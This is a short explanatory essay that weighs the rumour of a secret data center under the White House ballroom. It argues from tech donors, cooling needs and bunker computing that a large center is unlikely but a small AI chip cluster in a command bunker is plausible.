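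Technology companies' donations to the White House ballroom are not evidence that the government is building a data center beneath it. People who believe in the data center point to donors such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, which sells data software to the military. But these companies have many other reasons to please a president, such as pending regulations and government contracts. The donors also include two tobacco companies and a railroad, so a donor's business does not show what is being built.

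A big data center is also unlikely for engineering reasons. Putting a billion-dollar site underground would hide its chips from satellites, but it would have to release more than 30 MW of heat through cooling towers or long rows of chillers in one of the most photographed places in the country. The site would also have little benefit, since officials can use a data center in Virginia over a secure line.

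A small cluster is much more plausible. About 1,000 H100-equivalents would need only chillers of the size a hospital uses. Any modern command bunker contains computers, and one that had to keep working after an attack cut its outside lines might well have its own AI chips. The theory could easily be true if it means only this, but that would not be evidence of a secret project to train advanced AI.

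The government can't easily stop the guessing. If officials denied that a data center existed, reporters would ask about a missile defense post or a laboratory next, and any refusal to answer would look like confirmation. So officials have reason to say nothing about any of them, and believers can treat their silence as a clue. Joe Webster treats a lack of evidence in much the same way in his theory about the military complex near Beijing.
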